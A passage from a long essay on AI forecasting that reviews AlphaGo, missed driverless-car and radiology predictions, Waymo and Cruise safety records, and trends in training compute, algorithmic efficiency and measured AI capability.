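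The effect of added effort is harder to calculate, though it would be odd if there were none. Individuals, pairs and small university groups had written nearly all the earlier programs, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 at a company owned by Google. About a year before, experts at a game-AI gathering had generally agreed that a concerted push by a firm like Google could speed up progress. Coulom's forecast was off by eight years, and about six of those were error in the forecast itself. The other two are mostly what one would expect when a rich company takes up a problem that small groups had been working on, and an unforeseeable leap probably accounts for only months.

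### What people took it to mean

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, drew nearly the opposite lesson. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that AlphaGo contained very little that was new beyond earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". If a small addition to known methods can produce a large jump in ability, then smooth growth in inputs doesn't guarantee smooth growth in ability, and more general systems might jump too. The page also raises the question of whether there was any jump inside DeepMind, where staff could watch the program improve from week to week. The hardware tests show strength rising step by step as DeepMind added chips, which suggests that outsiders saw a leap partly because they saw only the finished program. The tests don't rule out a sudden gain when DeepMind first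 combined the networks with the search.

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published a different argument, about how people react to such events. He wrote that a fire alarm is useful less because it tells people about a fire than because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He cited an experiment in which students usually reported smoke filling a room when they were alone, but usually didn't when they sat beside actors who ignored it. He expected no AI result to work as a fire alarm for AGI, because after each one respectable people could still say AGI was decades away, and others could agree without looking foolish. He concluded that anyone who waited for an unmistakable signal before working on safety would wait too long.

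The argument is persuasive about crowds, but it has a weakness as a guide to evidence. People may stay calm after a result because they are looking to one another for cues or because the result gave them no reason to worry, and an outside observer can't tell which.

There were good reasons to stay calm about Go. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board and every game ends with a clear winner, so a program can generate 30 million perfectly labelled games for the cost of electricity. Few other jobs have these properties. Brundage was impressed by how well the methods scaled, but still called them general approaches to building narrow systems. AlphaGo could not have played chess without retraining. Silver and colleagues were more hopeful. They pointed out that Monte Carlo tree search had spread from Go to planning and scheduling, and thought their networks might also help with other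 problems that had seemed intractable.

Few people, if any, are known to have published a date for human-level AI before AlphaGo's match against Lee, then changed it and cited AlphaGo as the reason. Brundage gave no date for general AI and advised readers to be slightly less impressed than the headlines suggested. The main series of surveys of AI researchers began a few weeks after the match, so it has no earlier results for comparison. Shane Legg, whose company built AlphaGo, kept his forecast of 2028. This was reasonable, because he already expected deep learning to keep working and had little reason to change his date when it did. The people with the most reason to revise their forecasts were those who had thought Go required some human insight that machines lacked, but few of them had written down a year.

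## Driverless cars and radiology: forecasts that were too early

Go programs beat top human players years before the date Coulom had forecast, but driverless cars missed nearly every date that companies set for them. This happened even though the type of neural network used in AlexNet also made cars much better at detecting what was on the road. Hinton, who helped build AlexNet, also made a forecast that was too early, about radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and scans.

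"Self-driving" can mean several things, and forecasters often mixed them up. SAE International, an engineering society, grades cars by level. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road constantly. At Level 4 it needs no human supervision under certain conditions, such as inside a mapped part of a city. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere, but nobody has built one.

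### What the companies forecast

Google began its driverless car project in January 2009. The company's founders set the engineers ten routes of 100 miles each, and by late 2010 the cars had completed every one without a person taking over. In September 2012, Governor Jerry Brown signed a law at Google's headquarters allowing driverless cars on California's roads. He arrived in a Prius that steered itself, with the engineer Chris Urmson in the driver's seat, according to Insurance Journal's *Calif. Governor Green Lights Driverless Cars* (2012). WGBH (2012) reported that Brown said it would be "the easiest thing to work out" who should get the ticket if such a car ran a red light.

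Google said that its dozen cars had driven more than 300,000 miles without an accident. At the same event, its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that self-driving cars would be commercially available within a decade, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012). *Google's Self-Driving Cars Made Legal In California* (Jackson, 2012) reports a hope that the cars would drive on public streets within five years. Brin's ten-year prediction is the better one to judge for accuracy, because the five-year hope is a paraphrase and Google was already testing on public streets.

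| Forecaster and date | Claim | What had happened by the due date |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google, September 2012 | commercially available within a decade | driverless taxis in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco; no such car on sale |
| Nissan, August 2013 | several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | driver assistance only |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, September 2013 | cars drive 90% of miles themselves within three years | highway assistance that a driver had to watch |
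| Urmson, Google, March 2015 | his son, then 11, would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | a small group of test riders near Phoenix could ride without a safety driver |
| Musk, January 2016 | owners can summon a car from across the country within two years | no such feature |
| Ford, August 2016 | a car without a steering wheel or pedals, in volume, for ride services in 2021 | no such car; Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
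| Lyft, September 2016 | self-driving cars give most Lyft rides within five years | human drivers gave nearly all of them |
| General Motors, November 2017 | large-scale robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch |
| Musk, April 2019 | over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | none |

Brin's forecast was the most accurate. It was modest enough to be true on a generous reading, since from 2020 anyone in one part of Phoenix could pay for a driverless ride. Forecasts of driverless cars for sale, or of nationwide services, were much further off. Tesla did not open a robotaxi service until June 2025, in Austin, with a safety monitor in the passenger seat.

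Musk kept moving his date later. In 2013 and 2015 he put full or nearly full autonomy about three years away, in 2018 one year away, and in most years since then he has expected it by the end of that year. Legg kept the same date for human-level AI, so his forecast could be tested. Musk was also selling the product. When investors sued over his statements, Tesla's lawyers argued that the statements were "corporate puffery", and in 2024 a judge dismissed the case on that ground. Company forecasts like these are partly advertising and partly targets for staff, so they are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

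Some of the forecasters revised their predictions. In March 2016 Urmson told an audience that the wait for driverless cars might be three years or thirty, depending on the place. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in April 2019 that the industry had overestimated how soon they would arrive.

### Disengagements, crashes and Cruise

For years the main public measure was the disengagement, an occasion when the safety driver took over or the system handed back control. California required companies testing there to report their disengagements and mileage each year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. Google's project, which became Waymo in 2016, went from about 1,200 miles per disengagement in the first report to about 13,000 in 2019.

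The ranking was a poor guide to progress. Companies had a lot of freedom over which events to count and could choose easy roads, and a cautious safety driver made a company look worse. The Chinese firm Baidu went from 206 miles per disengagement in 2018 to 18,050 in 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo. The second figure came from six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, so it isn't good evidence that Baidu's cars became nearly ninety times better in a year.

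Crash reports have flaws too. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research body funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was engaged. Only 22% were bad enough that an ordinary driver would probably have called the police. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies.

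A demonstration of a driverless car could come years before a public service. In October 2015 Google let Steve Mahan, who is blind, ride alone through Austin. Five years later, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Waymo (2023) reported that by February 2023 its cars had driven their first million miles without anyone at the wheel, with two collisions of the kind people report to the police.

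Cruise was then its main American rival. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company stopped its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later admitted that a report to federal regulators had left out the dragging. In December 2024 General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis.

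Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, but it was disastrous here because someone was under the car, a situation for which engineers had few if any recorded examples. An Uber test car had already killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk and the safety driver was not watching the road. Ordinary driving provides many examples of lane-keeping but very few of either situation. A car that has learned from examples may therefore drive very well on average and still make a terrible mistake in a situation it has rarely encountered.

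### Why 99.9% per mile is far too low

Suppose a car drives 99.9% of miles without a serious error, and that errors are independent. It would finish a 100-mile route about 90% of the time (0.999^100). Google's 2010 demonstration required roughly this level of reliability, since a team that could repeat failed attempts would soon complete all ten routes.

A taxi service must be far more reliable than 99.9% per mile. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, using figures from the state regulator, that the average ride with a passenger aboard in California is 4.25 miles. At 99.9% per mile, about one such ride in 236 would include a serious error. At 500,000 rides a week, there would be about 2,100 serious errors a week.

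Human drivers are better than people tend to assume. Waymo estimates that on the streets where it operates, human drivers have 3.77 crashes with any injury per million miles, and 0.21 with a serious injury or death. A car that drives 99.9% of miles without an error would still make 1,000 errors in a million miles.

| Standard | Events per million miles | Success per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical car | 1,000 serious errors | 99.9% |
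| Human, any injury crash | 3.77 | 99.9996% |
| Human, serious injury or death | 0.21 | 99.99998% |

Most errors don't hurt anyone, but if even one in 100 caused an injury, the car would cause 10 injury crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. If every error caused an injury, the car would have to cut its error rate by a factor of about 265 to match human drivers. A team that halved its errors every year would need eight years to do that, and twelve to reach the standard for serious injuries. Passengers on a short trip would see little difference between the early and late versions, so a good demonstration is weak evidence of when a product will be ready. Musk made a similar point in May 2017, when he observed that nobody would sleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand times, but he still expected people to be asleep at the wheel in about two years.

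Google's 300,000 crash-free miles in 2012 were also weaker evidence than they seemed. At the human rate above, drivers would average about 1.1 injury crashes over that distance and have a one-in-three chance (e^(−1.1)) of having none. Google's cars also had safety drivers.

Evidence about deaths takes longer still. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which drops below 5% only when n is greater than about 3/r. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they had a lower death rate. Waymo's cars passed 250 million driverless miles only in 2026, and some have been involved in fatal crashes, so it will take more miles to compare their death rate with the national one.

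Driverless cars can also be unreliable by getting stuck. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. By that measure the cars need help about once every 200 miles, which is worse than 99.9% reliability per mile. The service works because the car can usually stop safely and wait for an employee to advise it. The software therefore didn't have to be competent in every situation, as long as it was harmless in nearly all of them and paid staff could deal with the ones it couldn't handle.

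### The service in 2026

Waymo gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated that growth to a million rides a week by early 2026. Rides had doubled about every five months, so the calculation was correct, but the next doubling took about a year. Waymo was giving just over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, and more than 500,000 later in the year, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026).

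Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by the end of October. In February, it served six metropolitan areas and announced plans to add more than 20 cities that year. Tesla was also running cars without a supervisor in several cities in Texas and Florida, but they had covered only about 3.3 million miles by October.

Sceptics have had to revise their forecasts too. In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo's passengers in San Francisco can now do nearly that. Waymo's use of remote staff partly supports Brooks's forecast, but his date still looks at least eight years too late.

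Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human rate of 3.77. It reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. These are the company's own calculations. They adjust the human figure for the neighbourhoods Waymo serves and for unreported injury crashes, and both adjustments could be somewhat off. But IIHS found a very similar 81% reduction in injury crashes over an earlier 50 million miles. For all police-reportable crashes, it found a smaller reduction of 68%, with a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and a slight increase in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

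Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its cars have had more trouble. Waymo stopped freeway trips for more than two months in mid-2026. In November, it announced that it was pulling its cars off all US freeways after several traffic incidents, according to FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*.

The service is also expensive to run. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, Hong reports, though not all of that loss is Waymo's. In California that quarter, 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove had no rider aboard, and those miles cost money and require remote help just as paid miles do.

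### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists by 2021, though he allowed that it might take until 2026.

Part of the forecast soon looked correct. In 2017 a Stanford group that included Andrew Ng reported that CheXNet, a convolutional network trained on about 112,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. The following year John Zech and colleagues tested similar networks on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on these than on X-rays from the hospitals that had. The networks had also learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, which helps predict pneumonia only when it is more common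 at some of the hospitals than at others.

Later systems have done well in real clinics. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, software sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist instead of two read most of them. Radiologists still read the mammograms, but they had 44% less reading to do and found more cancers.

Hospitals have kept hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, which uses hundreds of AI models, had more than 400 of them in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. American training programmes offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, about 4% more than in 2024. By then American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. In a 2024 survey of European radiologists, 48% of respondents said they used AI, but the true share is probably lower because people who use AI may be more likely to respond.

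Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. When researchers timed radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver, image reading took about 36% of their working time. They spent the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. A machine that read every image perfectly would still leave radiologists most of their work, and if it made scans cheaper, doctors might order more of them.

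Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair correction of his claim about AI's ability, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists. Training takes nine or ten years in the United States from the start of medical school, so if medical schools had followed his advice, hospitals would now be short of thousands of specialists they still need.

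### Overestimated ability or slow deployment?

These forecasts may have failed because forecasters overestimated what the systems could do, or because laws, costs and habits kept the systems out of use even though they could do the work.

For cars before 2020, the first explanation, that the technology wasn't ready, is much stronger. Regulation can't explain the delays at either Waymo or Tesla. Arizona had welcomed driverless testing since 2015 and imposed few requirements, yet Waymo kept safety drivers in most of its cars there for years. It had strong commercial reasons to remove them, so presumably it didn't think the cars were ready. Tesla had hundreds of thousands of cars on the road and an impatient chief executive, but its cars still needed drivers to supervise them.

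After 2020, slow deployment explains more of the delay. Waymo had a working service in Phoenix but took six years to reach 15 cities. Part of the reason was engineering, because snow, freeways and unfamiliar streets bring new rare cases. But Waymo also had to wait until August 2023 for California's permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, and it needs vehicles, depots and staff in each new city. In radiology, slow deployment is harder to separate from lack of ability. Networks that failed at a new hospital lacked ability, even if they had scored well on tests. Later systems were better, but they faced questions about who is liable for a missed tumour and who pays for the software, and they covered only part of a radiologist's job.

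The choice matters for forecasts of human-level AI. If ability was the problem, forecasts that extend a trend in test scores will probably be too early, because most tests measure average performance and many jobs depend on worst-case performance. Forecasters can correct for this by estimating what failure rate is acceptable in a job and then predicting when AI will reach it. For driving, that would have added years to every forecast in the table.

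If the forecasts were too early because deployment was slow, forecasters can keep their dates for when AI will gain an ability and move only its economic effects later. The safety risks could still come early, because a laboratory could have a system with dangerous abilities well before it appeared in ordinary workplaces. People who judged progress by the products around them would get little warning. Someone who wanted to misuse the system also wouldn't wait for the regulatory approval that ordinary uses may need.

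The lag also varies greatly between jobs. A robotaxi company has to buy cars and satisfy regulators, and one bad mistake may close it. Software used through a web browser has none of those delays, and ChatGPT spread in weeks. Its users can also often notice an error and try again. AI research is probably more like web software than robotaxis, because a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. A forecaster who expected all work to be automated as slowly as driving would therefore probably predict the automation of AI research too late.

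## Training compute: how its growth was measured and used in forecasts

Companies that promised driverless cars had no trend in failure rates to extend, but people forecasting AI as a whole had a trend in training compute. They used charts of it from 2018 on, and soon disagreed about how fast it had grown and how long anyone could afford to keep increasing it.

### Two ways to estimate it

Developers rarely publish a FLOP count, so outsiders work one out from the design of the model or from the chips that trained it.

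A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training must then work backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about 4 more. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

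The other method needs no knowledge of the design:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed of each × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applies the method to AlexNet, which trained for about 5.5 days (475,000 seconds) on two graphics cards with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second each. OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation. Multiplying the training time, number of cards, peak speed and utilisation gives an estimate of about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

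OpenAI also counted AlexNet's operations directly. The network needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs per picture, and it went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times. With the same factor of 6, the total is 4.9 × 10^17. The two methods don't always agree this well, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. (The shortcut for language models fails here. AlexNet has only 60 million parameters but applies each filter all over the picture, so counting parameters would give an answer about twelve times too low.)

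### OpenAI's 2018 trend

The same analysis, best known as OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), made training compute a standard part of AI forecasting. It used 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's Go programs of 2017. OpenAI picked results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. It found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, it would have grown 7-fold. (OpenAI originally wrote 3.5 months and used an 18-month Moore's law, as AI Impacts recorded.)

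Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. Until 2014 most of the training runs used one to eight graphics chips, and from 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100. Then researchers found ways to split training across many more chips, and companies paid for them. Higher spending can increase compute much faster than better chips can, but only as long as companies can afford to keep spending more.

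OpenAI acknowledged that past trends can't show how long growth will last, but argued that "even the reasonable potential for rapid increases in capabilities" made it critical to start work on safety and misuse at once. This is a modest and good use of the trend, because it requires only that nobody could confidently rule out several more years of growth.

However, a chart of systems that used a lot of compute doesn't show which research matters most. OpenAI itself listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. The transformer in that paper used roughly one twenty-thousandth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

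### Three eras, and a slower doubling time

Four years later, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues compiled data on 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022 for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Each system had to learn, improve on earlier results and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. They dropped a few systems with unusually little compute and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the remaining systems' training compute.

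The multiples in the table follow from the doubling times. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year.

| Trend | Systems | Doubling time (95% range) | Growth in a year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× | 7× |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× | 1,500× |
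| Large-scale systems, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× | 67× |
| OpenAI's trend, 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | 11.5× | 205,000× |

The large-scale era overlaps with the deep learning era. Beginning with AlphaGo, a few company projects used 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute as other projects, and their compute seems to have grown more slowly since.

OpenAI estimated that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, while the longer study by Sevilla and colleagues estimated 5.7 months. The difference seems to come mainly from when each dataset ended. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. They still had 31 systems, so the number of systems doesn't explain the difference. The start date hardly matters either, since they got 5.6 months starting from 2010 and 5.7 starting from 2012.

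The difference comes from the chart's end date and the very large systems near it. For the years after 2017, the doubling time was 4.5 months. Measured growth over the whole decade is slower than in either part because the two fitted lines don't meet. The earlier line ends near 10^21 FLOP and the later one begins near 5 × 10^19, a drop by a factor of 20. A few very large systems, especially DeepMind's Go programs, had raised the end of the earlier line.

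AlphaGo Zero, an unusual Go program, had made growth in training compute look explosive as the last point on a chart, but using it as the starting point made growth look almost flat. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov measured forward from AlphaGo Zero and found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much training compute. That implied a doubling time of more than two years.

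Separating the large systems from the rest deals with this problem, but the separation is partly subjective. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale systems by eye and then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They said they weren't confident in the distinction, and that with so few large systems, the slower growth among them might be noise.

### Forecasts that cost would end the growth

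OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the growth of training compute. In 2018 it believed the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so it thought growth could continue for several more years.

Carey (2018) replied within two months that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. He estimated that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, until between early 2022 and mid-2028, depending on budgets and chip prices. The 3.5-year figure can be reproduced by assuming that spending rises to 1 per cent of American GDP and chips get no cheaper. A later outside estimate put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million. One per cent of GDP was then about $200 billion, or 12.5 doublings more, which would take about three and a half years at 3.4 months per doubling.

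The starting cost in this calculation is very uncertain, but a tenfold error in it moves the date by less than a year. The growth rate matters much more. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the same budget lasts six years.

Two more warnings followed, which Sevilla and colleagues summarise. Neil Thompson and his co-authors argued in 2020 that progress was becoming infeasible because deep learning's compute use was growing faster than hardware improved. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended OpenAI's 3.4-month trend and concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made it unsustainable. They thought a slowdown might already have begun. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020. With compute doubling every 3.4 months, a single training run would cost more than the annual output of the US economy by about the end of 2026, unless chips became much cheaper.

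They were right about that trend. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP. That month Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research institute that several of the three-eras paper's authors later founded, estimates that Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026. Extrapolating the old trend would therefore have overestimated the largest run by a factor of about 50,000.

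But growth did not slow much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The July edition gave a 90% range of 4-fold to 6-fold. Anyone who took the warnings of 2020 to 2022 to mean that compute was levelling off would have been badly wrong. The 9.9-month doubling time for large-scale systems also underestimated growth. Extrapolating it from early 2022 gives about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for mid-2025, but Grok 4 used about 35 times as much. The 5.7-month doubling time would have given a figure within a factor of about four of Grok 4's.

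The sceptics mostly underestimated how much companies would pay. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in compute, so most of that growth came from higher spending. In 2018, OpenAI cited the world's $1 trillion hardware budget to show how far away the absolute limits were. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI alone is now approaching that figure.

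### How solid the recent numbers are

The newest compute estimates are in some ways weaker than the old ones, because the leading companies disclose less. To find models likely to have used more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched for models that scored at least as well on tests as those already known to have used that much. This is a sensible way to find such models, but the resulting list is poor evidence that compute raises scores, because the models were chosen partly by their scores.

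The estimates also cover only the final training run, so they can fall even when a developer's total compute rises. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

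The reaction to GPT-4.5 also shows how quickly people announce the end of a trend. Headlines in late 2024 claimed that scaling was dead, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4.5's disappointing reception in February 2025 seemed to support them. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, came out that same month.

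Growth in training compute may slow because training runs may soon stop getting longer. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, presumably because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. It expects training runs for the leading models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. After that, companies could keep compute growing at the same rate only by adding chips faster.

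The supply of chips may be the harder limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If the largest runs grow 5-fold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, the leading laboratories must roughly double their share of the world's new chips every year. They can do this for a while, because others currently use much of the world's AI compute. Once the laboratories have most of it, their growth can't outpace total production for long, and that production already costs close to $1 trillion a year. This argument is better than those of 2022 because it compares two measured growth rates instead of extending one based on 15 systems, though the earlier sceptics had reasonable grounds to think that budgets wouldn't grow much more.

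### Getting more from each operation

Researchers also find ways to reach the same result with less compute, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published the best-known measurement in 2020, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained newer image networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy and measured the compute each one used. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Training to that accuracy now took about 10^16 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^17. At the same utilisation, AlexNet's two graphics cards could have finished in about three hours instead of more than five days.

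The rate depends on the task. In the same paper, Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer could match an earlier translation system with 61 times less compute after only three years. For images, they measured only the compute needed to match AlexNet, an old target, and newer methods may help much more with tasks that AlexNet couldn't do.

Later studies fitted statistical models to many systems at once. For image recognition, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated a halving every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving perhaps 4-fold a year, compared with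 1.7-fold in OpenAI's 2020 measurement.

These figures are far apart, and more data may not bring them together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the language estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. The largest part of the gap came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage increases with compute. The gain was thousands-fold at the scale of the largest models but far smaller for a small model. A yearly rate of algorithmic efficiency is therefore incomplete without the scale it applies to.

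### Effective compute

Forecasters often multiply the two kinds of progress together. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. With Epoch AI's growth rate and the eight-month halving time for language models:

- training compute grows 5-fold a year
- efficiency grows 2^(12/8), or about 2.8-fold a year
- effective compute grows 5 × 2.8, or about 14-fold a year

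A model trained in 2026 with the most compute available would be about as good as one trained with 2025 methods on 14 times the largest amount available in 2025. This yearly increase, which combines more compute with better methods, is a little faster than OpenAI's 2018 estimate of growth in training compute alone.

The uncertainty grows quickly, however. The lower ends of the two ranges, 4-fold and 1.8-fold, multiply to about 7-fold a year, and the upper ends, 6-fold and 5.3-fold, to about 32-fold. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 20,000-fold at the lower rate and 32 million-fold at the higher one. Both rates are unlikely to lie at the same end of their ranges, so the true uncertainty is smaller, but quoting only the central multiple leaves out most of it. Multiplying the rates also assumes that the two factors are independent. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest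 that they aren't, because some methods improve efficiency more when the compute budget is larger.

### From compute to ability

Past growth in training compute can support forecasts of future training compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 and growth stays between 4-fold and 6-fold a year, somebody will train a model with 10^28 FLOP between about March and September 2027. Limits on chips or money could delay this, but the forecast is specific, and people can check it if companies disclose enough.

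Projecting a model's training compute does not establish what the model could do. Legg had the same problem in 2009, when he extended a chart of supercomputer speeds but left the algorithms as an open question. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed growth rates for compute and efficiency, but it also needed an assumption about how much compute human-level work would take.

The link is strongest for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Scaling laws predict loss from compute fairly well, but a low loss matters only for the abilities that come with it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI saw its models become capable of transformative work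 in cybersecurity and mathematics when the loss fell below 0.8. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those values. Even a forecaster in 2023 who predicted the 2026 loss perfectly couldn't have inferred the abilities from it.

A model's ability can also change a great deal while its loss stays nearly the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's products improved enormously in those years, mostly because the company trained its models further after they had learned to predict text, and taught them to reason at length before answering. Mint's *Explained* reports that OpenAI lists this among the measure's weaknesses. The loss then fell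 steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The earlier flat stretch may partly reflect a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, so its exact shape is uncertain.

Progress on broader measures of ability has also sped up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score among models that don't reason at length rose by 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, with no matching jump in the growth of training compute. The cause is uncertain because, as Epoch AI notes, companies also began to let models compute for longer on each question and to use more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

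METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. A forecaster who extended the compute trend and assumed a fixed gain in ability for each tenfold increase in compute would have missed the speed-up. Outsiders will find the evidence hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers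 move faster.

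## GPT-3 and scaling laws: forecasts move earlier, 2020 to 2022

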